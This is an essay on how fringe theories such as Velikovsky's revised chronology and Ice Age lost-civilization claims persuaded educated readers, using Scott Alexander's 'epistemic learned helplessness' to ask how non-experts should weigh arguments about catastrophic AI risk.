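# Fringe Theories That Persuaded Educated Readers, and What They Show About AI Risk Arguments

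## The rule of not following arguments one cannot refute

A fringe theory is a claim about a specialist subject that nearly all specialists reject and that its supporters argue mainly to the public. Such theories, on subjects including ancient history, medicine and the authorship of famous plays, have persuaded intelligent, well-read people with no training in the subject. This raises the question of what readers should do when an argument in an unfamiliar field looks sound and they cannot find anything wrong with it. In a much-discussed answer, the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that they should sometimes leave their opinion unchanged, a view he came to through a book he read when he was young.

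The book was *Ages in Chaos* (1952), in which Immanuel Velikovsky, a Russian-born physician and psychoanalyst, argued that the accepted history of ancient Egypt is about five centuries out of step with that of Israel. In *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander recalls finding it so persuasive that he could hardly bring himself to look for criticism. When he did read the critics, he could not believe he had fallen for Velikovsky, and when he read the replies to the critics, he felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds, and each time whatever he had read last seemed obviously right.

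Alexander got out of this by sampling other fringe authors, not by reading better scholarship. Some were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, all of them had what looked like overwhelming evidence, and their theories excluded one another. Noah's Flood might be a distorted memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike. At most one of the four theories could be right, so at least three of the arguments that had felt like proof to him were wrong. He concluded that he was simply gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he chose to believe the professors of archaeology.

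### The rule and its limits

Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for the condition of an animal or person who has stopped trying to escape something unpleasant because earlier attempts failed. Alexander calls his own policy epistemic learned helplessness ("epistemic" means "about knowledge"). He has stopped trying to judge arguments about ancient history because his earlier attempts failed. If somebody brings him a good argument that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians think, he will agree that it makes complete sense and go on believing what he believed before. This policy, here called the refusal rule, is not to change one's mind because of an argument one cannot refute.

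Alexander justifies the rule in one parenthesis, using probability theory. A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before hearing a particular argument for it. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by a ratio: the chance of meeting an argument this convincing if the claim is true, divided by the chance of meeting one this convincing if the claim is false. Suppose a reader gives Velikovsky's chronology a 1% chance of being true. If true theories in the field come with arguments that convince her 90% of the time, and false theories with arguments that convince her 30% of the time, the ratio is 3, and a convincing argument should move her from 1% to about 3%. If the false theories also convince her 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 1%, however convincing she finds the argument. Alexander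 thinks the second case describes him when he reads about ancient history.

Elsewhere, Alexander writes that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. This goes further than the calculation, which only leaves the prior unchanged, and 1% is a slight possibility. The calculation also doesn't settle where the prior should come from. Alexander took his from the archaeologists, so in practice he both ignores the clever argument and adopts the specialists' view. Adopting their view requires specialists who broadly agree.

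Alexander says he trusts his own reason in most matters and follows the rule only for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". This excludes a historian reading Velikovsky, and a layman who meets an unfamiliar argument in a field with no particular record of plausible nonsense. Alexander would apply the rule much more widely to people who are easier to out-argue than he is. He thinks politicians, swindlers and smooth-talking lovers could talk the average uneducated person into anything, so a flat refusal to believe whatever sounds weird is a sensible defence. He concludes that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, it is a mistake to follow arguments wherever they lead, or at least that this should be the last intellectual skill anyone learns.

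He has the same problem in medicine. Theories that trace every illness to some obscure chemical in a little-known metabolic pathway sound very convincing to him unless he is an expert in that area. He approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until a long series of trials and meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) has confirmed them.

He also admits that the rule has a drawback. People who never learn to follow it are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but in his view they are also the only people who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false. He is glad that such people exist and that most people are not like them.

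Scott Alexander posted *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* on LiveJournal on 3 January 2013, and readers began disputing its rule in the comments within hours. The original is now offline, though copies survive, and in 2019 Alexander put a slightly edited text on Slate Star Codex. Most of the edits soften the wording. For example, the "average high school dropout" whom he could argue into a corner became the "average uneducated person". He also cut a passage about *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, Gary Taubes's attack on standard dietary advice. The book had frightened him because it made a strong case that the medical establishment can be badly wrong. He had no good way to decide whether to dismiss it as another Velikovsky or to stop trusting the establishment, and if he stopped, he did not know how much else he would have to throw out. Neither version of the essay answers that question.

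### Why a non-expert can fail to rebut a false argument

A non-expert here is a reader without working knowledge of the field in question, however educated in other fields. An example from the dispute over Egyptian dates helps explain why such a reader, even with time and a good library, can fail to find the flaw in a false theory.

Velikovsky's scheme requires Egypt's accepted dates to be some five and a half centuries too early. The accepted dates for Mycenae (the centre of Bronze Age Greece), Crete and the Syrian port of Ugarit all fit Egypt's, which seems to refute him. But the philosopher Hugo Meynell (1985), whom Velikovsky had persuaded, pointed out in *Ancient History in Chaos* that archaeologists had worked out the dates for those places from Egypt's in the first place. Digging can show which of two layers is older, but to give a layer a calendar year the excavators needed a link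 to a country whose calendar they could reconstruct, and that country was Egypt. If Egypt's dates are wrong, the others are wrong by the same amount and will still agree with them. Borrowing a comparison from Wittgenstein, Meynell likened the appeal to those other dates to buying a second copy of the morning paper to check the first.

This is a good argument. A non-expert who examines it will find that its main premise has respectable support (Meynell quotes an archaeologist from 1921) and that the logic holds, because dates that all come from one source cannot confirm that source. But the argument omits relevant evidence that doesn't depend on the Egyptian calendar, and only someone who knows the field will know that such evidence exists.

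The historian William Stiebing (1985) raised an objection to Velikovsky's chronology in *Should the Exodus and the Israelite Settlement Be Redated?* Velikovsky accepted that Mycenaean pottery belongs to the same period as Egypt's Eighteenth Dynasty, and he held that this was also the period of the Israelite monarchy in the ninth century BC. Mycenaean pots should therefore turn up in Palestine's ninth-century layers, which archaeologists call Iron Age II. They turn up instead in Late Bronze Age layers, beneath the whole of the Iron Age. The charge of circularity does not apply to this objection, because a lower layer is normally older whatever calendar one uses.

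Radiocarbon dating, which estimates the age of once-living material from the decay of its radioactive carbon, offers another way to test Velikovsky's chronology. In *Radiocarbon-Based Chronology for Dynastic Egypt*, Christopher Bronk Ramsey and colleagues (2010) combined 211 measurements on short-lived plants with historical evidence for the lengths of reigns. Reign lengths give the spacing between kings but not the calendar years, so the calendar dates depend on the radiocarbon measurements. The team put the start of the New Kingdom, which opens with the Eighteenth Dynasty, between 1570 and 1544 BC. Meynell's article gives the conventional date as 1573 BC, which Velikovsky's shift of five and a half centuries would move to about 1020 BC. That is more than five hundred years later than the radiocarbon range. The team did find a regional offset in Nile Valley plants, but it was 19 radiocarbon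 years, far too small to explain the difference.

Nobody could have expected a reader of Meynell's article to work this out. The 211 measurements came twenty-five years later. To raise the pottery objection, a reader would have to know what Mycenaean pottery is, which layers it comes from, and that Velikovsky had committed himself on its date. Meynell even listed a radiocarbon result on Velikovsky's side, an analysis of pollen from a Greek site that seemed to show more olive growing in the supposed "dark age" than in Mycenaean times. A determined sympathiser can also answer Stiebing's objection by asking whether the layers themselves need redating. Stiebing's notes cite a paper from a 1978 conference in Glasgow whose title raises the question of whether there can be a revised chronology without a revised stratigraphy (the study of the order of layers). A reader who follows the exchange that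 far is back in Alexander's labyrinth, and needs more knowledge to judge each reply than the one before it.

A specialist can judge such theories much more easily. In *Immanuel Velikovsky and the History of Israel*, the Old Testament scholar Claude Mariottini lists some of Velikovsky's claims, including that the female pharaoh Hatshepsut was the Queen of Sheba and that King Saul drove out Egypt's foreign rulers. He says that anyone who knows the history will see the incongruity immediately, but that most of Velikovsky's readers may not know that history.

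The specialists' reasons are also hard to get hold of. *How to Date a Pharaoh*, by the Egyptologist Leo Depuydt (2005), lists three disadvantages of ancient chronology compared with biology or geology: nobody can rerun Egyptian history in a laboratory, historians see the past only through reports of uneven reliability, and most of the evidence has perished. Editors at the Biblical Archaeology Society, introducing Depuydt's explanation of the standard dates, conceded that few people grasp the whole system and that scholars too often answer its challengers with "trust me". Alexander made the same complaint in the comments under his 2013 essay, writing that evolutionary biologists have answered creationists point by point but real historians rarely bother with pseudohistorians. Outsiders therefore hear a careful case for the pseudohistory and almost no reply.

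An outsider can usually find out the expert consensus, meaning the view that the great majority of specialists share, as shown by surveys, reviews or official assessments. Specialists who share a consensus can still disagree about much else. *Radiocarbon dating pinpoints chronology of Egyptian kings* (2010), a news report on the radiocarbon work, described the new dates as broadly in line with earlier estimates, yet they put the reign of Djoser, an early pyramid-building king, 50 to 100 years earlier than some experts had favoured. Specialists long disagreed over where the great volcanic eruption at Thera, in the Aegean, falls in the sequence of pharaohs, and *The Minoan Thera eruption predates Pharaoh Ahmose* (Bruins and van der Plicht, 2025) reopened the question with radiocarbon dates from museum objects. But no mainstream scholar has accepted Velikovsky's five-century revision of the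 chronology, according to the Biblical Archaeology Society's editors.

### Two questions, and the evidence that bears on them

Alexander's story is about one reader and one field. It leaves open how, and how often, false theories persuade educated people, and whether AI risk arguments belong in the same class as Velikovsky's. AI risk arguments here are arguments that advanced AI could cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control or a comparable catastrophe. Most people who meet one are non-experts, and many cannot refute it. Whether they should treat it as Alexander treats a new theory of the Early Bronze Age depends on how closely AI risk arguments resemble Velikovsky's.

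Case histories can show that something happens and how, but not how often. Alexander's essay, a case history drawn from his own memory, shows that an intelligent reader can believe both sides of a dispute in turn. The well-known cases are also not a fair sample, because they are mostly theories that became famous and that specialists continued to reject. Few people write the history of a strange argument that readers sensibly ignored, and an outsider's theory that wins becomes ordinary textbook science. Because of this selection effect, nobody can use a collection of failed theories to estimate the chance that the next strange theory is false.

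It takes a survey to find out how many people in a population accept a claim, and whether graduates accept it more or less often than others. The cause is harder to determine. If graduates proved less likely to believe in Atlantis, the reason might be what they learned at university, the abilities that got them there, or the people they spend time with. Answers also depend on the wording, since many people who would call a lost civilization possible would not call it a fact.

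An experiment can isolate a cause. A researcher might randomly assign volunteers to read a chapter of Velikovsky either alone or with Stiebing's objection attached. If the two groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the objection caused the difference. The weakness is that the experiment doesn't resemble ordinary reading, because the volunteers spend half an hour on what a researcher hands them, whereas Alexander sought out his books and read round after round of replies.

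Alexander argues in a parenthesis about Bayes that if false arguments convince a reader exactly as often as true ones do, the reader learns nothing from being convinced. This philosophical argument is valid, but whether its premise is true for a given reader in a given field is a factual question that requires the other kinds of evidence.

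## Velikovsky and his readers

*Ages in Chaos*, the book that captivated Alexander, was the companion to Velikovsky's stranger and much more famous *Worlds in Collision* (1950), which claimed that Venus was once a comet and nearly hit the Earth at the time of the biblical Exodus. Because *Worlds in Collision* made claims about planets as well as ancient history, scientists could test it without relying on old texts, and those tests eventually led one of its leading defenders to give it up. The historian Michael Gordin reconstructed the affair from Velikovsky's archive in *The Pseudoscience Wars* (2012).

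### How the theory held together

Velikovsky's project began as a reply to Freud. In *Moses and Monotheism*, which Velikovsky read in Tel Aviv in 1939, Freud argued that Moses was an Egyptian priest, that the Israelites murdered him, and that the biblical story was a disguised memory of the crime. Velikovsky hated this conclusion but kept Freud's method, according to a review of Gordin's book in the London Review of Books. He read ancient myths as a psychoanalyst reads dreams, as distorted records of real events. Unlike Freud, he took the Hebrew Bible to be a reliable record and used it to calibrate the others.

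He then looked for agreement. An Egyptian text called the Ipuwer Papyrus laments a series of disasters, which he thought resembled the plagues of Exodus. He found floods, fire from the sky and battles between gods in Babylonian, Greek, Indian, Chinese and Mexican sources too. If peoples who had never met told the same stories, he reasoned, they must have lived through the same events, and events on that scale must have come from the sky. The myths also told him what the cause was. The Greeks said that Athena sprang from the head of Zeus. Velikovsky identified Zeus with Jupiter and Athena with Venus, so Venus must have come out of Jupiter. (Carl Sagan, the astronomer who became his best-known critic, objected that the Greeks never identified Athena with any planet.)

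In Velikovsky's account, a huge comet expelled from Jupiter passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC. Dust from its tail turned the rivers red, an electrical discharge parted the Red Sea, and hydrocarbons from the tail became petroleum in the ground and manna for the Israelites. Fifty-two years later the comet returned and briefly stopped the Earth's rotation, which is why the sun stood still for Joshua. The comet then became the planet Venus, but it had disturbed Mars, which made several close approaches to the Earth between 747 and 697 BC. These lengthened the year from 360 days to 365¼. As evidence for the shorter year, Velikovsky cited old calendars with twelve months of thirty days.

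The sources matched on events but not on dates, and Velikovsky concluded that historians had the dates wrong. He revised them in *Ages in Chaos*. He read the Ipuwer Papyrus as an account of the plagues, which put the Exodus at the collapse of Egypt's Middle Kingdom. On this chronology, the foreign kings who ruled Egypt after the collapse reigned during the centuries of the biblical Judges, and the Eighteenth Dynasty, which followed them, began in the time of King Saul.

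In a 1974 debate with scientists in San Francisco, Velikovsky used his new dates to defend his astronomy. His supporter Lynn Rose edited the record, *Transcripts of the Morning and Evening Sessions of the A.A.A.S. Symposium*. The astronomer Stephenson had matched a text from Ugarit to an eclipse in 1375 BC, using a calculation that assumes today's motions of the Earth and Moon. If the match was correct, nothing could have seriously disturbed the Earth's motion since then. Velikovsky answered that his reconstruction placed Ugarit's library in the ninth century BC, so the calculation did not fit.

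When physics stood in his way, Velikovsky held that a physical law must give way to an established historical fact. *Science, Democracy, and the Ironies of Pseudoscience*, Lacy's review of Gordin's book, identifies this as the root of his errors. But the way he established his facts was also partly circular. In his *Afterword*, a reply to his critics, he explained why he believed that manna fell but not that it fell in double portions on Fridays and never on Saturdays. He reasoned that many peoples told of food from heaven, and a near collision with Venus could have produced it, whereas only the Israelites mentioned the Fridays, and nothing physical could explain them. It is sensible to check whether many peoples tell the same story, but he also used the near collision to decide which testimony counted as evidence for the near collision. Readers who marvelled at how well the legends fitted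 the theory were looking at legends he had chosen partly because they fitted.

Velikovsky had to explain why nobody remembered these catastrophes. He blamed "collective amnesia", arguing that they had hurt humanity so badly that people forgot them or turned them into allegory, as patients do with private traumas. He thought the same repression explained why astronomers reacted to his book with such fury, so he could count their hostility as further evidence that he was right. By Alexander's point about Bayes, it was no evidence at all, because astronomers might well be furious at a truth they could not bear, but they would also be furious at nonsense that a science publisher was selling as science.

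### The campaign against Macmillan

The public heard of the theory before the book came out. *Harper's Magazine* ran a preview in January 1950, and *Newsweek*, *Reader's Digest* and *Collier's* followed. The publisher, Macmillan, was the leading American house for science textbooks. It had sent the manuscript to outside readers in two rounds. According to Lacy, two of the scientists among them rejected the science entirely but still endorsed the book, because they thought Macmillan wanted advice on a popular title.

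Harlow Shapley, who ran the Harvard observatory, and several colleagues wrote to Macmillan urging it to withdraw Velikovsky's book, and some scientists threatened to boycott its textbooks. Macmillan published on 3 April anyway and listed the book under "Science" in a catalogue for professors. Within two months it gave in and passed the rights to Doubleday, which had no textbook division. Macmillan also fired the book's editor, James Putnam. Gordon Atwater of New York's Hayden Planetarium, who had planned a sky show based on the book, also lost his job.

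Gordin thinks these scientists felt less secure than they looked. Stalin had imposed Trofim Lysenko's crank genetics on Soviet biology in 1948, and American scientists faced McCarthyism at home. They feared what could happen to a science that outsiders controlled.

The astronomers' campaign against the book gave Velikovsky a largely justified grievance. *Newsweek* wrote of "Professors as Suppressors". According to *Velikovsky's Worlds in Collision* (2012), the columnist George Sokolsky denounced the scientists after reading only the excerpts in *Collier's*. Marketing staff at both publishers used the suppression story to sell copies. Historians of Egypt and the Near East mostly kept quiet, and Carl Kraeling, director of the University of Chicago's Oriental Institute, remarked in 1950 that their silence worked better than the astronomers' scandalous attempt at suppression.

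It is harder to say how much the campaign helped Velikovsky. *Worlds in Collision* topped the *New York Times* list for eleven weeks and stayed in the top ten for twenty-seven, according to velikovsky.info, a website about him. After four magazine previews, it might have done so without Shapley. Turney (2012), in *The Pseudoscience Wars*, another review of Gordin, judges that the protests had little effect on the rise of the ideas. The campaign's later effect is easier to see. By 1952 the first excitement was fading, according to The Nation's *From Visionary to the Fringe*, and in 1963 the political scientist Alfred de Grazia helped revive it by devoting an issue of his journal to how scientists had treated Velikovsky, a subject he had because of the boycott.

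Einstein criticized both Velikovsky's book and the attempt to suppress it. In July 1950 he asked Velikovsky to stop sending him material, but from late 1953 until his own death in April 1955 he often had him to his house in Princeton, where both men lived. Shortly before he died he told the historian I. B. Cohen that *Worlds in Collision* was not a bad book: "The only trouble with it is, it is crazy." He also thought that pressing a publisher to suppress a book was "an evil thing to do". Both judgements can be right, since professors can bully a publisher over a book that really is wrong. Many of Velikovsky's followers took the bullying as a reason to think that the scientists had no answer.

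### Who believed it

By one estimate, the book had sold millions of copies by the late 1970s. Its most devoted readers were students. A group of science and engineering students invited Velikovsky to Harvard in 1972, and the BBC and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation made respectful documentaries that year. Student societies called Cosmos and Chronos published a pamphlet listing eight or more of his predictions as confirmed, and Lewis and Clark College in Oregon held a symposium that promised a speaker from NASA. The pamphlet and the symposium both appear in *More Velikovsky Paraphernalia* (2012). One disciple told his draft board that his belief in Velikovsky was a reason he should not have to go to Vietnam.

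In the *New Yorker*, the critic Alfred Kazin connected the book's appeal to fear of the atomic bomb, saying it played into "the small talk about universal destruction that is all around us now". Velikovsky's lectures fit that reading, since he told students that belief in a safe and orderly solar system was wishful thinking. But this is an interpretation by critics and historians, and nobody seems to have asked buyers why the book appealed to them.

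A better-documented pattern is that readers who knew half the subject were impressed by the other half. The historian of science William Ashworth, in the Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsky* (2022), remembers reading the book in the late 1960s as a physics undergraduate. He laughed at the celestial mechanics but was awed by the mythology, which he knew nothing about. Sagan told of a professor of Semitics who had the opposite reaction, dismissing the ancient history as nonsense and admiring the astronomy. Sagan himself reacted like Ashworth, and in his critique he called the collection of legends "stunning". Daniel Kline of the University of Cincinnati Medical Center, a scientist embarrassed by Velikovsky's other supporters, wrote in an exchange with Gardner in the *New York Review of Books* that the evidence from ancient texts was the most interesting part of the book.

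Each of these readers had information that he didn't fully use. If an author is hopeless in the one field a reader can check, that is some reason to doubt him in the others. It is not proof, because a bad astronomer might be a good mythologist. But Ashworth and the Semitics professor could have settled a good deal by talking to each other.

Academics could be persuaded too. In 1997 Elizabeth Anderson opened a newsgroup discussion, *Information on Velikovsky*, because a friend, a respected professor, was about to publish a book arguing that Velikovsky's views had merit and that Sagan had lied about them. She found these claims hard to believe but did not know how to answer them.

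Even a reader who was right could lose confidence. In a letter printed under Maynard's *The day Venus hit the Earth* (2016), Kim Masters recalls that as a Princeton sophomore in 1965 he challenged Velikovsky's claim that the Oedipus of Greek legend was really the pharaoh Akhenaten. Velikovsky replied in the student newspaper with 2,000 words headed "Lesson For a Sophomore". By Masters's account, the reply did not refute the evidence but left him feeling like an ignoramus. He regained his confidence when two professors, one of them a distinguished Egyptologist, wrote in to say that the evidence was on his side.

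### The predictions that came true

Velikovsky's best argument, which won over some scientists, was that his predictions had come true. He had said that Venus was very hot and that Jupiter gave off radio noise, and by the early 1960s astronomers had confirmed both. In December 1962 the Princeton physicist Valentine Bargmann and the Columbia astronomer Lloyd Motz wrote to *Science* to credit him with predicting both first. They disagreed with his theories but thought his other conclusions deserved another look. Harry Hess, who chaired geology at Princeton, told Velikovsky in 1963 that he knew of no specific prediction Velikovsky had made that had since proved false.

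A successful prediction supports a theory to the extent that it would have been surprising if the theory were false. Neither of these predictions does well on that test. Ten years before *Worlds in Collision*, the astronomer Rupert Wildt had argued in a leading journal that Venus was hot because its atmosphere traps heat from the Sun, which is essentially correct. Velikovsky gave no temperature, and he thought Venus was still hot from its violent early history. But Venus gives off no more heat than it receives from the Sun, so there is no leftover heat to explain.

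Jupiter, like every object warmer than absolute zero, emits some radio waves. Its radio waves were remarkable because they come from charged particles caught in a strong magnetic field. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, Velikovsky had expected them to come from Jupiter's atmosphere, which he believed the expulsion of Venus had left electrically charged.

Some of Velikovsky's predictions also failed, and the supporters' pamphlet did not list them. He held that the comet's tail was rich in hydrocarbons and that Venus should still have them, but the planet's atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide, with clouds of sulphuric acid. When someone in San Francisco asked whether any of his predictions had failed, he said he knew of none. Sagan then asked him which organic compound could match the clouds' measured optical properties, which a solution of about 75% sulphuric acid matched well. Velikovsky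 replied that he had never said the clouds must be hydrocarbons, that he had written "I assume", and that chemists had not examined most of the hundreds of thousands of organic molecules. Later he pressed Sagan to agree that some hydrocarbons might exist low in the atmosphere. Sagan asked how much, and Velikovsky said it was not a question of quantity. That made his prediction almost impossible to disprove, because any trace of hydrocarbons would satisfy it.

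### San Francisco, 1974

The American Association for the Advancement of Science held the debate on 25 February 1974. The chairman opened by saying that none of the organisers believed Velikovsky was right, and that they were holding it as a public service because millions had read him. Velikovsky thought he won. He put the audience at fourteen hundred and said that only he got a standing ovation. Rose's transcript records thirty-five seconds of applause after Velikovsky's paper, though Rose was hardly neutral and filled the text with his own bracketed comments.

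The exchange with Peter Huber, a statistician from Zürich who read cuneiform, shows why an audience might have scored it that way. Huber's strongest evidence was a total eclipse recorded in Chinese annals for 17 July 709 BC. The argument came from then-unpublished work by Stephenson and a colleague named Muller, and Huber had heard of it only that January. A securely recorded Babylonian eclipse of 136 BC shows how quickly the Earth's spin and the Moon's motion change. Huber said that calculating back to 709 at that rate makes the eclipse total at the Chinese capital. If Mars had later come close enough to shift the Earth's axis and lengthen the year, the calculation should not have matched the Chinese record.

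Velikovsky pointed out that the annals did not say where the observers stood. He then addressed a Sumerian hymn that Huber had cited to show that people knew Venus as the morning and evening star before the catastrophe. He said that Sumerian had survived for centuries as a sacred language, like Latin, so the language proved nothing about the hymn's age. He added that people could have seen Venus before the catastrophe anyway, because it had left Jupiter thousands of years before it approached the Earth. He finished by asking Huber whether he could read Sumerian. Huber admitted that he was less familiar with it than a specialist, and the room laughed.

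Everyone present could see who did better in the cross-examination, though almost none of them could judge the translations. Even Leroy Ellenberger, the defender who later changed sides, thought Huber's other main exhibit, a set of Babylonian tablets on the movements of Venus, was not decisive enough to refute the theory.

### Orbits and ice

The planets' orbits were a firmer test of Velikovsky's theory. A planet of mass m circling the Sun (mass M) at average distance a has orbital energy −GMm/2a, where G is the gravitational constant. Its angular momentum, a measure of its motion around the Sun, is m√(GMa(1−e²)), where e measures how stretched the orbit is. Planets that pass close to one another can exchange energy and angular momentum, but the total of each must stay the same. Velikovsky's defenders proposed a sequence of orbits that kept the total angular momentum constant. Ellenberger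 objected that it left an enormous surplus of energy.

A comet on an ellipse between Jupiter's orbit and the Earth's has an average distance from the Sun of about 3.1 times the Earth's. For Venus today, the figure is 0.72. By a rough calculation, Venus would have to lose about 2 × 10³³ joules to move from the first orbit to the second. That is close to the energy needed to pull the Earth away from the Sun altogether. Stretching the Earth's year from 360 days to 365¼ would take about one per cent of that amount.

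The present orbits of Venus and the Moon are also evidence against Velikovsky's account. Close encounters tilt and stretch orbits, but Venus's orbit is almost a circle and lies nearly in the plane of the others. The astronomer Philip Plait notes that a planet passing near enough to swap atmospheres with the Earth would have thrown the Moon away or left it on a very elongated path, but the Moon's orbit is nearly circular. Velikovsky conceded that his planets broke Newton's laws, and he appealed to electromagnetic forces to explain their motion, but those forces are practically zero between planets.

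Greenland's ice offered a test that needed no mathematics. Snow there builds up in yearly layers, and scientists could count them back at least 7,200 years in a core drilled at a site called Dye 3. Velikovsky claimed that the comet filled the air with debris and darkened the sky for forty years after the Exodus. As Ellenberger explains in his letters in Anderson's newsgroup discussion, that debris would have left a heavy band of dirt at the right depth. There is none, and the acid from ancient eruptions is comparable in amount to what single recent eruptions leave. Bristlecone pines that were alive before 1500 BC also lived through the time when Velikovsky thought a catastrophe had killed every tree. When Ellenberger put this to him in 1978, he answered, "So? They survived."

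Radiocarbon dating also contradicts Velikovsky's revised chronology, placing the start of the New Kingdom more than five hundred years earlier than the chronology does. Ellenberger added that ice cores show no sign of a great eruption in the tenth century BC, when the chronology would require Thera to have exploded. This argument is weaker because it assumes that Thera erupted during the Eighteenth Dynasty, and radiocarbon work by Bruins and van der Plicht suggests that it erupted earlier.

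### How one defender changed his mind

Ellenberger, who had a degree in chemical engineering, found *Worlds in Collision* in a Missouri bookshop in 1969. He wrote so many letters defending it against Sagan that Velikovsky telephoned him in December 1977. He became a regular visitor and confidant, sold "Velikovsky's right!" T-shirts with permission, and rose to senior editor of *Kronos*, a journal devoted to Velikovsky's ideas. In their last conversation, two days before Velikovsky died in November 1979, Ellenberger got him to agree to read some references on escape velocity, which Velikovsky and his allies had been getting wrong for years. The biography at velikovsky.info gives this account in Ellenberger's own words.

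In January 1982 *Kronos* sent him to a scientific meeting in Washington to hand out literature. There he had a long talk with Jeremy Cherfas, a writer for *New Scientist*, who answered many of his points with arguments he couldn't rebut. He had been explaining away the ice-core evidence since 1977, but he could no longer do so after *Science* published the Dye 3 results in December 1982. By 1984 he was setting out the problems in *Kronos* itself, and in December 1986 he resigned after it printed Rose's unrefereed attack on the ice-core research.

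Ellenberger also blamed the other side for how long this took. He wrote in 1984 that Sagan, Isaac Asimov, the science writer Martin Gardner and others had mostly offered "polemic, ridicule, and caricature", full of errors that Velikovsky's supporters could easily spot. He had a point. Sagan himself had been surprised at how little earlier criticism there was and how rarely it dealt with the central claims, according to velikovsky.info's *Carl Sagan*. In San Francisco, Velikovsky complained that Sagan had told a Cornell audience that frogs and mice fall from the sky in *Worlds in Collision*. Sagan conceded that Velikovsky does not say mice fell, and called it "almost true" that he does not say frogs did. A supporter who caught Sagan misreporting the book had a reason, though not a good enough one, to ignore what he said about orbits.

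Amateurs can sometimes reason their way out of such a theory. Ellenberger did it without becoming an Egyptologist or an astronomer. He needed evidence he could easily understand, such as the missing layer of dirt in the ice cores, and an informed opponent who would talk to him seriously. But he was a trained engineer with unusual access, and it took him thirteen years. In 1977 he had sent the editor of *Kronos* a critical paper by R. G. A. Dolby, and only later did he recognise that it was enough to refute the theory. Rose, a philosophy professor, looked at the same ice cores and argued that the Dye 3 core was too fractured to trust. Ellenberger answered that the drillers had kept its pieces together, and that the core that shattered was an earlier one. A reader who had only their two articles could not have told who was right.

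Some checks require little expertise. In November 1974 the physicist Michael Friedlander confronted Velikovsky with quotations that he had altered. Velikovsky quoted the astronomer R. A. Lyttleton as saying that Venus and its neighbours "must have originated" from the giant planets, but Lyttleton had written that "it is even possible". Any reader could have found the change by looking up the original in a library. The reviewer in the London Review of Books suggests watching for authors who make a great show of how scientific they are, though he admits the sign is unreliable. An honest outsider who expects dismissal might behave in much the same way.

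One convert's case also doesn't show how often believers change their minds. Ellenberger's 1987 letter offered Dolby's paper to more than 180 people, and none of them asked for it. But they were committed followers, who made up a small fraction of Velikovsky's readers. His public following shrank quickly after his death, and Turney found that hardly anyone under fifty had heard of him. Most readers who once found *Worlds in Collision* convincing must have rejected it or lost interest, but there is no record of whether an argument was the reason.

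## Lost civilizations and ancient visitors

Velikovsky lost most of his following when he died. The theory that a forgotten advanced civilization once taught the rest of the world has lasted much longer, partly because new authors keep taking it up and changing the details. It still unsettles educated people. In *Why Joe Rogan Believes In Fake Archaeology*, the political journalist Nathan Robinson recalls watching Randall Carlson, a believer in Atlantis, present his evidence on Rogan's popular podcast. Robinson was fairly sure that a real archaeologist would know it was wrong, but he couldn't rebut it himself and wondered whether he had to question his disbelief.

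### From Donnelly to Hancock

The modern theory goes back to Ignatius Donnelly, a Minnesota congressman. In *Atlantis: The Antediluvian World* (1882), he treated the sunken island in Plato's dialogues as a real place from which civilization had spread. A year later, in *Ragnarok*, he added a comet to the theory. The Cardiff University archaeologist Flint Dibble told Robinson that *Atlantis* was a bestseller and in many ways the first clear book of pseudoarchaeology.

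In *Earth's Shifting Crust* (1958), Charles Hapgood, who taught history at a college in New Hampshire, proposed that lopsided polar ice can make the Earth's whole outer shell slide over the layers beneath it, carrying temperate lands to the poles within a few thousand years. Einstein wrote the foreword shortly before his death, around the time he was receiving Velikovsky at home. He called the idea original and simple, and said it would be of great importance if it continued to prove itself, a condition that people who cite his support tend to leave out. He also identified its doubtful assumption, that the crust could move easily enough over the inner layers. Geologists have since established that the crust moves as separate plates, at a few centimetres a year.

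The Swiss hotelier Erich von Däniken replaced the lost people with visitors from space in *Chariots of the Gods?* (1968), which sold in the millions. Ronald Story, a former philosophy student who worked for the gas and electric company in Tucson, published a book-length rebuttal in 1976. Carl Sagan wrote the foreword and was glad that somebody was taking the time to answer von Däniken.

In *1421* (2002), Gavin Menzies, a retired British submarine commander, argued that Chinese treasure ships had reached America and charted most of the world decades before Columbus. His theory is less strange than theories about Atlantis or aliens because the ships and their admiral, Zheng He, were real, but Chinese records document their voyages only as far as East Africa.

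Graham Hancock, a British journalist with a degree in sociology, is now the best-known author on lost civilizations. In *Fingerprints of the Gods* (1995), he used Hapgood's theory of a sliding crust to explain how a lost civilization was destroyed. Since *Magicians of the Gods* (2015), he has blamed a comet instead. He still believes in the civilization, which suggests that his belief never depended on the evidence for the catastrophe.

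### The case for a civilization lost in the Ice Age

In a long reply to his critics on his website, Hancock says that archaeologists' preconceptions bias their judgement without any conspiracy. He denies alleging a cover-up, though critics often describe him as doing so.

During the Ice Age the sea was up to 120 metres lower than it is now, and its rise flooded about 27 million square kilometres of coastal land. If an advanced society lived on those coasts, its remains are under water, where archaeologists have mostly looked for shipwrecks. They have also done little work in the Sahara, which was green for long periods, or under the Amazon forest. Around 12,800 years ago fragments of a comet struck the Earth and the climate changed abruptly. A few survivors took their knowledge to hunter-gatherers elsewhere. This would explain why so many peoples have stories about a flood and about wise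 strangers who came after it. It would also explain why farming, writing and monuments then appeared in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, and why some early peoples seem to have known more astronomy and geography than they could have worked out alone. Plato put the end of Atlantis at about 9600 BC, close to a rapid rise in sea level that geologists call Meltwater Pulse 1B.

Some of the claims about lost civilizations are true. The sea did rise, and nobody has surveyed most of the drowned land. Archaeologists have also had to revise their view of early builders. At Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, people put up huge stones around 11,000 years ago, thousands of years before the first known cities.

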